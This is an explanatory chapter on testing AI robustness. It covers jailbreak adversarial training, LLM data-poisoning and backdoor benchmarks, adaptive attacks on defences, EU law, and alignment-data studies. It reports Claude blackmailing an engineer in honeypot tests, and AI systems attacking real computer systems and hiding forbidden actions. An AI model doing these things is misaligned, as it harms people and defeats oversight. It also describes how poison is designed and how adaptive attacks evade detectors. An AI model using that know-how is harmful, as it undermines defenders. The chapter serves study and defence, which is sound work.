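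Here $h(x)$ is the representation of a harmful request and $y_{\text{refusal}}$ is a refusal. Changing the representation directly avoids a slow search over words and isn't tied to any particular wording. However, the permitted changes may include representations that no prompt could produce and exclude some that a very different prompt would produce. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) proposes training on simulated representations of a jailbroken model instead.

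Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, note that earlier adversarial training, including MixAT (2025), which combines both approaches, consistently made models refuse too many harmless requests. Their own method trains on prompts. An attacking model rewrites harmful requests and learns by reinforcement from the reward

$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

The attacker's reward is the product of two factors. The first measures how specific and convincing the target's answer is, and is zero if the target refuses. The second measures whether the answer still serves the original request. If the factors were added instead, the attacker could earn half the reward by turning the request into a harmless one. The attacker gets no examples of known jailbreaks.

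The defender is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Reinforcement learning on about 800 harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites raised the share of rewrites it refused from 0% to 48%. The researchers then trained it on its own best refusals, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests and helpful answers. They tested it on five kinds of attack it hadn't seen in training. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1. The rows for individual attacks use JailbreakBench, one of the two sets of test requests.

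| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, mean of all attacks | 0.479 | 0.272 |
| AutoDAN (prompts evolved by mutation) | 0.509 | 0.128 |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the prompt after each refusal) | 0.705 | 0.565 |
| Translation into languages such as Zulu | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Refusal of ordinary harmless requests | not given | 0% |
| Refusal of harmless requests that look harmful | not given | 55.6% |
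| General ability (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.42 | 5.50 |

The 0% refusal rate may not hold for other harmless requests, because the test requests came from Alpaca, the same collection as the harmless training examples. The main result is also hard to interpret. Against PAIR, the defender refused 11% of the JailbreakBench requests both before and after training, so the lower score reflects less convincing or specific answers, not more refusals. The model's loss of general ability could also have caused this.

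### Does it generalise or only cover known attacks?

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that their attacker discovered basic techniques that many jailbreaks share, and that the defender therefore learned something general. As evidence, they trained a second defender the same way on prompts from PAIR. Its mean harmfulness score fell by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the main defender, and most of the improvement was on PAIR itself. This is good evidence that training on one kind of attack gives narrow protection. It doesn't show that an attacker without examples is necessary, because they didn't test a mixture of several known attacks, which might have done as well.

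The harmless requests that the defender refused suggest that it learned a spurious correlation between fiction and harm. It answered 96% of harmless questions about the privacy of public figures and 76% of those about definitions, but only 8% of those set in games or stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge that it judges the framing of a request and not the user's intent, but they consider this a reasonable trade-off because role-play and pretence are so common in real jailbreaks. The correlation would explain why the defender did well against unseen attacks with similar framings but worse than before on translated requests, which don't need a fictional framing.

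The evidence so far suggests that adversarial training generalises to attacks framed like the training attacks, even if a different program produces them. It doesn't support the same conclusion for attackers who change the framing or adapt to refusals. More rounds of training may help. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that three rounds reduced the mean score by 76%, with smaller gains each time.

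Their harmless training examples were ordinary instructions, while many of the harmful ones were stories and role-play, so the framing alone often predicted the right response. The remedies for biased data suggest adding harmless stories and role-play with helpful answers, which they didn't test. This would weaken the link between framing and response, just as extra images of waterbirds on land weaken the link between background and bird type in the Waterbirds data.

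## Designing and judging a robustness test

A robustness test compares how a model performs with and without a particular fault in its data or inputs. Most misleading results come from choices that people make before running it, so the order of the steps matters:

1. State the fault or the threat model. "Robust to missing data" could mean that 10% of values are missing at random or that one laboratory has stopped reporting.
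2. Choose a measure that would show the failure. For a spurious correlation this is worst-group accuracy, for a backdoor it is the attack success rate, and for imputed data that will feed an estimate it is a distance between whole distributions.
3. Build matched conditions that differ only in the fault and the defence.
4. Keep a test set from another source, such as a hospital that supplied no training data.
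5. Tune every setting on other data, and use the test set once.
6. If the threat is a person, attack the defence with full knowledge of how it works.
7. Report performance on clean data, and false alarms, beside the robustness figure. A chatbot that refuses every request is perfectly robust to jailbreaks.

### Matched conditions

Suppose a company wants to know whether a filter protects its fine-tuning data from a backdoor. The numbers below are invented.

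| Training data | Examples removed | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 94% | 1% |
| Clean | Those the filter flags | 92% | 1% |
| Poisoned | None | 94% | 88% |
| Poisoned | Those the filter flags | 92% | 30% |
| Poisoned | The same number, at random | 93% | 85% |

The first row shows how often the unwanted behaviour occurs without any attack. The second shows how much the filter harms the model when a company's data were clean all along. The last row rules out the possibility that the backdoor weakens simply because the model trains on less data, regardless of which examples are removed. All five models need the same settings and number of training steps. Otherwise, those differences could also affect the results.

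*PoisonForge*, a May 2026 benchmark by Sun, Suri and colleagues, fine-tuned 12 language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison taught a model to work a chosen name, place, animal or year into a particular kind of writing, such as poems. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time on average. With full training, which updates all the weights, it succeeded 4.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that full training dilutes the poison. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, and in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments of Souly and colleagues, a lower learning rate alone meant that an attacker needed several times as many poisoned examples. Testing each method at several learning rates would separate the two explanations.

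### Keeping the test set unseen

The same benchmark also shows how easily a test set can influence the design of the system it tests. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from an attack's design whether its success rate would be high, medium or low. It was right for 71.2% of attacks on poems when tested on language models left out of its training, but for only 47.9% and 37.8% on two story-writing tasks. They then added the average length of a task's input as a feature and trained the classifier on two tasks at a time. Its accuracy on the story tasks rose to 74.7% and 82.6%.

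The researchers chose average input length as an explanation after seeing the results for all three tasks. The longer a task's average input, the less successful the attack was, so length was a natural choice. It may well be a real cause, but testing that would take a fourth task.

Choosing the best of many versions has a similar effect, even when a group has many more than two validation images. If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best will typically score about 85% on a test set of 200 cases.

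### What 40 test cases can show

Small groups are where robustness usually fails, and also where tests have the fewest cases. If a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases right, a standard 95% interval for its true accuracy (the Wilson interval, with $z=1.96$) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 32 correct answers out of 40, $\hat p$ is 0.8. The interval is centred at 0.774 and extends 0.121 either way, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

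Now suppose a new method gets 36 of 40 right. A paper would report a gain of ten points in worst-group accuracy. If the two methods had different test cases, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +25 points. Testing both on the same 40 cases helps, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. But even if the new method corrected four errors and made no new ones, two equally good methods would produce four disagreements that all favor the same method one time in eight. With no new errors, the new method would need at least six corrections to get below the usual 5% threshold. An 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 80% to 90% with separate samples requires about 200 cases for each method.

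When there are many groups, the worst one also looks worse than it is. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups of 40 cases, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 70%. A fix that appears to raise the worst group from 70% to 78% may have changed nothing, particularly if the 78% comes from new cases.

These intervals only account for the choice of test cases. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change the result much more. In the agent-backdoor experiments of Hu and colleagues, three runs with the same settings gave attack success rates up to 59 percentage points apart. More test cases wouldn't have narrowed that range, so a report should give the result of every training run separately.

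### One try, any try and every try

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer now and a harmful one later. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A behaviour that occurs in 2% of tries has a probability of $1-0.98^{32}\approx0.48$ of occurring at least once in 32 tries. Two papers could therefore correctly report 2% and 48% for the same model, if one reports the rate per try and the other the rate per 32 tries. A tester who never sees the behaviour in 32 tries can only say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 9%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 2% behaviour at least once, the tester needs 149 tries.

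The formula assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. If a behaviour always occurs on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, the share of prompts that produce it at least once stays at 2% however many times each is tried. Real cases tend to lie between these extremes. Hu and colleagues' middle-sized model ran the attacker's program in 10.9% of tries. If every request had carried that risk, 97.5% of them would have led to at least one success in 32 tries, but the measured figure was 51.9%. The successes must have been concentrated in certain requests or certain training runs. A tester therefore needs the success rate per try and the share of requests with at least one success, along with the number of different prompts.

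Someone relying on a model usually needs it to be right every time, whereas an attacker can retry. If a model gets each of $k$ independent steps right with probability $p$, it gets them all right with probability $p^k$. An agent with a 97% chance of getting each step right therefore completes 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The same five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so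 most of their failures came from inconsistency rather than a missing ability. Pictures caused 73% of all wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

The figures don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. A seed question entered the benchmark only if at least one of five models failed it in four tries during May and June 2026. Kelly and colleagues also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. This selection makes sense for finding weak spots. The gap between single-try and consistent accuracy is real on these questions, but it could be much smaller on a random sample of what users ask.

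### Attacking the defence

A weak attack can make a useless defence look strong. Suppose a developer protects an image classifier by rounding every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model sees it. Pixels at levels 100 and 101 both become 96. Because a tiny change has no effect on the loss, the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails, so the developer records high robust accuracy. But raising the pixel from 100 to 105, well within the usual budget of 8 levels, changes the model's input from 96 to 112, which is a bigger change than the attacker made.

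This is gradient masking, and it misled researchers for years. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven depended on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. An attacker can get past a rounding step by computing the gradient as if the step weren't there, and can handle a defence that changes the image at random by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 newer defences, even though most of the developers had tried to test against adaptive attacks, which suggests that developers are bad at attacking their own defences. In October 2025, researchers reported that recent defences for language models also failed under adaptive testing.

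Several signs suggest that a defence is masking gradients:

- Random changes fool the model more often than gradient-based ones.
- Changes made for a different, undefended model work better than changes made for the defended one.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit. (An unlimited attacker can replace a cat with a dog.)

An adaptive attack starts from what the defence relies on. If a detector gives each input a suspicion score $s$ and rejects those with high scores, the attacker includes the score in the search:

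$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,s(x+\delta)$$

A larger $\lambda$ produces inputs that the detector is less likely to flag but that may do less damage, so the attacker tries several values. The tester should first check that the attack breaks an undefended model, then keep increasing the number of steps or tries until the success rate levels off. If the success rate is still rising when the test ends, the reported robustness is only an upper limit on the true robustness.

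Adaptive tests of data filters are slower, because an attacker who rewrites poisoned examples has to train a new model to see whether they still work. A faster way is to run the filter on many rewrites first and train only on those that get through. The filter's designer should still do at least a few full training runs, because poison that gets through might have lost its effect, and if the filter catches 90% of the poison, the remaining 10% might be enough for the attack to work.

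When an adaptive attack fails, a better attacker or more effort might still succeed, and only a certificate can rule that out.

### What four benchmarks measure

A shared benchmark specifies the faults, the data and the measure, so results from different laboratories are comparable. But it also means that everyone tests the same few faults.

WILDS, a 2021 benchmark from a Stanford-led team, collects naturally occurring distribution shifts. In one task, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals, then has to find them in slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. Of these benchmarks, WILDS comes closest to the problem of faulty training data in ordinary use. However, it selects shifts that hurt standard models, so it can't show how common such shifts are.

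RobustBench, the ranking of image classifiers, uses the most standardised attack. Its rules exclude many defences that use randomness or hide their gradients, because the attack could overestimate their robustness. Nobody has tested the models outside its list in the same way, so they aren't necessarily weaker.

BackdoorLLM covers attacks that use explicit triggers in language models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* explains that BackdoorLLM sorts these attacks into four types by mechanism, such as poisoning the training data or altering the weights. In PoisonForge, the attacker's content appears without a trigger whenever the model does the targeted task, so PoisonForge's tests also measure how often that content appears in other tasks.

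| Benchmark | What a good result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| WILDS | A model copes with particular new hospitals, places or users | Resistance to poisoning or deliberate attacks |
| RobustBench | An image classifier resists strong attacks within a fixed budget of pixel changes | Resistance to other changes, or to poisoned data |
| BackdoorLLM | How known trigger attacks compare under one procedure | Safety from triggers or methods it doesn't include |
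| PoisonForge | Which designs of poison and ways of fine-tuning make an attack easier | Whether a filter or repair would stop the attack |

The summary figures in PoisonForge mix maximums and averages. For 11 of the 12 models, attack success exceeded 70% in the most successful of 16 designs, but the average over all designs was 38.8%. Average leakage was "below 0.5%", with a worst single case of 6.6%. The highest attack success is relevant because an attacker can choose a strong design, but a defender hoping to notice the leakage would also want its largest value.

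Both attack figures also come from poems, the easiest of the three writing tasks. On the two story tasks, average success was 22.0% and 12.3%. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned example, instead of once, roughly doubled success. Asking for longer texts reduced it, from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000. Model size had no significant effect, as ToxScreen also found for backdoors. A researcher who tested only long stories, with one mention per poisoned example, could have concluded that the models were fairly safe.

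Some of the measured success may not be due to the poison. When the target was a whole category, any animal on a word list counted as a hit, and poems often mention animals anyway. Sun and colleagues checked that unpoisoned models never produced the target words in unrelated tasks, but their main text gives no such baseline for the poems. The first row of a matched comparison would supply that baseline.

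The benchmark also includes no defences. Computing the loss on the instructions as well as the answers lowered average attack success from 38.6% to 17.7%, and Sun and colleagues suggest it as a simple mitigation. They didn't test it against an attacker who knows about it and might adapt, for example by repeating the chosen word more often.

### What European law requires

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act make part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applications and scoring credit. The main data requirement, quoted in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), is that training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Providers must also look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety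 or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them.

In the European Commission's text, Article 15 covers the finished system and requires providers to state its accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must guard against poisoned data, adversarial inputs and tampering with pretrained components. If a system keeps learning after release, they must reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its next training data. The article doesn't set a minimum score or prescribe a test, but it calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

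Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets these dates:

| Systems | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

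A system on the market before its compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has meanwhile published non-binding advice on data governance that refers to the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality.

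Measuring error rates by ethnicity or health status requires data that privacy law normally protects. A new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, replaces the narrower Article 10(5) and lets developers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. For systems that aren't high-risk, the article permits this work but doesn't require it.

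A reviewer can't tell from legal compliance whether anyone has tested for a backdoor. Under another July amendment, a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

### What the NIST taxonomy adds

The Act names poisoning and adversarial inputs but leaves providers to decide which attacker to plan for. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST helps them decide by classifying attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers' goals include making a system useless, making it produce particular wrong outputs, extracting private information and, for generative models, getting round restrictions on use.

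These categories make a claim like "secure against data poisoning" testable. For example, a test could specify that the attacker wants a particular wrong output, acts during fine-tuning, can add 10 examples to a set of 1,000 but can't alter other people's examples, and knows which base model the developer will use. Another tester can reproduce that setup, and a reader can see that it doesn't cover an attacker who publishes a tampered LoRA add-on for others to download. The taxonomy doesn't set a pass mark either, and it can only include attacks that people have thought of.

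### Questions for a reviewer

1. Which fault or attacker does the claim cover, and how strong was it in the test? Could a realistic attacker do something that the threat model forbids?
2. What would the result have been with no defence, with the same amount of data removed at random, or with a model that always gives the commonest answer?
3. Where did the test data come from, and could they share the fault in the training data?
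4. How many cases are behind the lowest score, and how many separate training runs? Does the interval for the improvement exclude zero?
5. How many versions did the developers try, and which data did they use to choose among them? Did the simple baseline get as much tuning as the new method?
6. Does a percentage count single tries, any success in several tries, or success in all of them?
7. Did the attacker know about the defence? Does the same attack break an undefended model, and had its success rate levelled off when the test stopped?
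8. Is each headline figure an average, a best case or a worst case, and do the figures beside it use the same kind of summary?
9. What happened to accuracy on clean data? At the rate of real attacks that the developer expects, how many false alarms would there be for each attack caught?

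## Which data interventions carry over to other models and other faults

A robustness test usually covers one model, one data set and one fault. Most people who read the result have a different model, different data or a different problem. Whether a data-stage intervention (a change to the training data or to how examples are weighted) still works for them depends on what differs:

- A larger model may learn more from each example, good or bad, so a filter that was strict enough for a small model may let too much through.
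- A model with another architecture may pick up a different shortcut from the same data.
- In another domain, the misleading feature may be harder to find or remove. Two methods that did well on Waterbirds and CelebA did worse than ordinary training on MetaShift.
- On data with another fault, the intervention may do harm, as when a method that boosts rare examples also boosts planted ones.

There is far more evidence about whether data interventions carry over between model sizes than about other kinds of transfer, probably because AI developers routinely choose data for large models by training small ones.

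### Comparing rankings

To test whether interventions carry over to other models, a developer can apply each one separately to the same starting data, train models of several families and sizes on each version, and check whether the interventions rank in the same order for every model. One version should be the unchanged data. The figures below are invented worst-group accuracies, in percent.

| Change to the data | Small model | Large model |
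|---|---|---|
| Balance the groups | 78 | 82 |
| Correct doubtful labels | 76 | 85 |
| Remove duplicates | 73 | 84 |
| No change | 71 | 80 |
| Remove outliers | 68 | 79 |

Five options make ten pairs. The two models agree on the better option in eight pairs, and disagree only on whether balancing beats correcting labels and removing duplicates. The decision accuracy is therefore 80%. Kendall's $\tau$, which subtracts the share of disagreements from the share of agreements, is 0.6. Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d$ between an option's two ranks. Balancing falls from first to third and two other options rise by one place, so

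$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times(4+1+1)}{5\times24}=0.7$$

None of these numbers measures how much worse the result is when a developer chooses the wrong intervention. A developer who applies the small model's best intervention to the large model gets 82%, three points below the large model's best option. Trying the small model's top two on the large model would have found that option. Rankings also don't show the size of the benefit. Balancing beats no change on both models, but by seven points on the small model and only two on the large one.

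### Choosing data with small models

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the pretraining corpus that works better for small language models also works better for larger ones. The study pretrained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora differed in their sources, filters and deduplication. The better of two corpora for 150-million-parameter models was also the better one for 1-billion-parameter models about 80% of the time.

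The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 of these decisions were wrong. But a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% as much compute as a 1-billion-parameter one, because every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, which makes training compute grow with the square of model size. Eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes did no better for the same compute.

Some of the disagreement is noise. Magnusson and colleagues found that the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model could vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With that much noise and one run per corpus, a corpus that is truly 1 point worse than another will score higher about 36% of the time. Rank agreement between two model sizes should therefore be compared with the agreement between repeated runs at one size.

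How well small models predict the results of larger ones also depends on the test. ARC Easy, a set of easy science questions, gave consistent rankings with about 100,000 times less computation than the target runs. Rankings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than chance until the models used nearly as much computation as the target. Scoring small models by the probability they gave to the right answer, instead of by whether it was their top choice, made five benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target's computation.

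Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that experiments like these use the same training settings for every corpus, while a developer would tune them to the chosen corpus. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original gave better results at one learning rate, but the deduplicated version did better when the rate was slightly higher.

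Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate $\eta$, which changes the validation loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^{\top}H\,\nabla\ell$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the training data's gradient matches the validation data's. The second depends on curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate $\eta$. Suppose corpus A changes the loss by $-\eta+2\eta^2$ and corpus B by $-0.9\eta+\eta^2$. A reduces the loss more at $\eta=0.01$, but at $\eta=0.2$ B reduces it by 0.14 and A by 0.12.

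Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested 23 versions of pretraining data on three model families (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT), tuning the large models separately for each version. The small models' rankings of these versions had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with those of a larger GPT-2 model at standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three families at rates below 0.0001. This is good evidence that rankings of pretraining data can carry over to larger models and other architectures, but only for models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on each document once.

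Both studies rank data by general language ability, not by worst-group accuracy or attack success. A low learning rate could even be the wrong choice for a safety test. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, attackers needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates, so a small run at a very low rate might not reveal a backdoor that the model would learn in the full run.

### What made CLIP robust

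The best-known evidence that robustness in image models can come from the data concerns CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images and released in 2021. CLIP matched a conventional network's accuracy on ImageNet, but it recognised 60% of sketches of the same kinds of object, while the conventional network recognised 25%. CLIP also differed from earlier models in its use of captions, its loss function and the size of its training set.

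In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on ImageNet photographs with their original captions and found that it was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from its more diverse training images, and that the captions and loss function contributed little.

To call a model unusually robust, one first needs to know how well a model of its ordinary accuracy would normally do on shifted data. John Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that the two accuracies rise together across many kinds of model and shift, close to a straight line after rescaling. If $\beta(a)$ is the usual accuracy on shifted data for models with ordinary accuracy $a$, a model's effective robustness is

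$$a_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(a_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Most changes of architecture moved models along the line, while CLIP was well above it.

This linear relation doesn't always hold. Miller and colleagues found it was much weaker on some shifts, including the WILDS tumour task. In 2022, Damien Teney and colleagues found real data sets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the shift, and argued that earlier studies had missed such cases by comparing too narrow a range of models. On data like these, a developer who chooses between interventions by ordinary validation accuracy could pick the less robust one.

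### Filtering before pretraining

An intervention's effect also has to last through later training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for filters that remove text about dangerous biology before pretraining. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Less than a tenth as much fine-tuning was enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. A likely reason is that refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals rather than teach the model the subject.

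A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it gets after training, such as a document returned by a search tool. The experiment shows that the effect of filtering can last through fine-tuning, but it tested only one model size. The same filter may not be enough for a much larger model, which might infer more from the remaining text. Anthropic has studied a less drastic alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to modules that a developer can switch on or off.

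### Subliminal learning

Some effects of data hardly carry over. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a teacher language model passes on a trait to a student model through unrelated data. They instructed a teacher to love cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining answers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

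The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Let both models start from parameters $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait shift its parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. If $J$ describes how a model's outputs on some inputs change with its parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's parameters by about $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is

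$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the inputs are about. If the models start from different parameters, $\Delta$ no longer describes the difference between them, so the argument fails.

Later work found narrower limits. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which adds matrices whose rank limits the number of independent directions in which the weights can change. The table shows the percentage of answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B that mentioned wolves after fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The prompts told the model that it was Qwen or ChatGPT. The baseline was 8.9%.

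| Prompt in training → in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 1.0 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen → none | 11.4 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Qwen → ChatGPT | 16.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT → ChatGPT | 61.0 | 95.7 | 17.9 |

The effect peaks at a middle rank and appears only when training and testing use the same prompt. The two rows with different prompts barely change with rank, so they probably show how each prompt affects the model's choice of animal, not transmission from the teacher. In these experiments, the effect vanished when training updated all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found the effect in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1.

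The claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA may go too far. Some of the clearest original results came from OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them. Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small digit classifier without LoRA. A test of synthetic data on one model can miss an effect that appears with another base model, prompt or training method, so a developer's final check has to use the configuration that will be deployed.

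### Alignment data that generalised, and data that didn't

Developers also want training on one kind of situation to improve behaviour in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several data sets and measured how often it used the unethical method.

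| Training data | Tokens | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting of answers | | 19% |

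The advice data look much less like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Training on them still gave the same test result as training on the test-like data, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. It also gave better results on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, which training on the test-like data did not improve. Training on examples close to the test therefore made the test less informative without fixing the wider misbehaviour.

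In the full procedure, a model rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that step, the advice was slightly less effective than the plain test-like examples (last row). Distance from the test was therefore not enough to make the data effective, and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues didn't report giving the test-like answers the same rewriting, so the effects of distance and answer quality can't be fully separated.

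Training on documents about those principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The experiments mainly used small and medium-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about the effect of scale or about other companies' models.

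Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from another Anthropic team, was more pessimistic. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* reports the best data sets found after many attempts, and its less successful ones fit Lindsey's description. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. However, good results on honeypots and audits did not rule out the recent incidents Lindsey mentions, in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

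### When one remedy undoes another

Remedies for bias and poisoning can work against each other because both often start by looking for examples that are hard for a model. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues measured this conflict on Waterbirds and CelebA in *Like Oil and Water* (2025). They added about 1% poisoned images, each with a trigger and a false label, then ran Just Train Twice, which repeats the examples that a first model gets wrong.

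On Waterbirds, the method picked out 94.6% of the waterbirds on land, as intended, but also 98.5% of the poisoned images. It picked out only 5.0% of the images in the two largest groups. Each image it picked out then appeared 100 times in the new training set, which at these rates raises the poison's share from 1% to about 11%. The attack succeeded 20.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the researchers kept the poison from being repeated. On CelebA, the figures were 97.7% and 0.3%. With 20 repeats instead of 100, the attack on Waterbirds succeeded more often, 66.6% of the time.

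Ordinary wrong labels cause the same problem. Another attack on CelebA used no trigger and changed only the labels of images from one large group, which resembles a systematic label error.

| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy lost in target group: ordinary training | Accuracy lost in target group: Just Train Twice | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy: Just Train Twice |
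|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 43.3% | 81.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

Just Train Twice kept most of its benefit when 1% of the labels were wrong and lost nearly all of it at 2%. The audited test sets averaged more than 2% wrong labels, so that amount isn't unusual. The experiment didn't test errors scattered over all the groups, which might do less harm than these concentrated ones.

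Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a loss threshold can't separate rare examples from poisoned ones. Suppose the first model gives landbirds on land an average probability of 98% for their correct label. If an attacker relabels such images as waterbirds, their recorded label has an average probability of 2%. If real waterbirds on land average 15%, the model fits the poison even worse than the rare birds, and any threshold that selects the rare birds will also select most of the poison. The proof assumes there is too little poison for the first model to have learned it.

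Removing hard examples has the opposite problem, because it can delete small groups along with the poison. EPIc, a defence that deletes examples whose gradients are unlike the others', removed almost all the poison but also most of the waterbirds on land. On a sample of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with EPIc and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from deleting the small group. Average accuracy was 94% either way, so a developer who looked only at the average wouldn't notice the difference.

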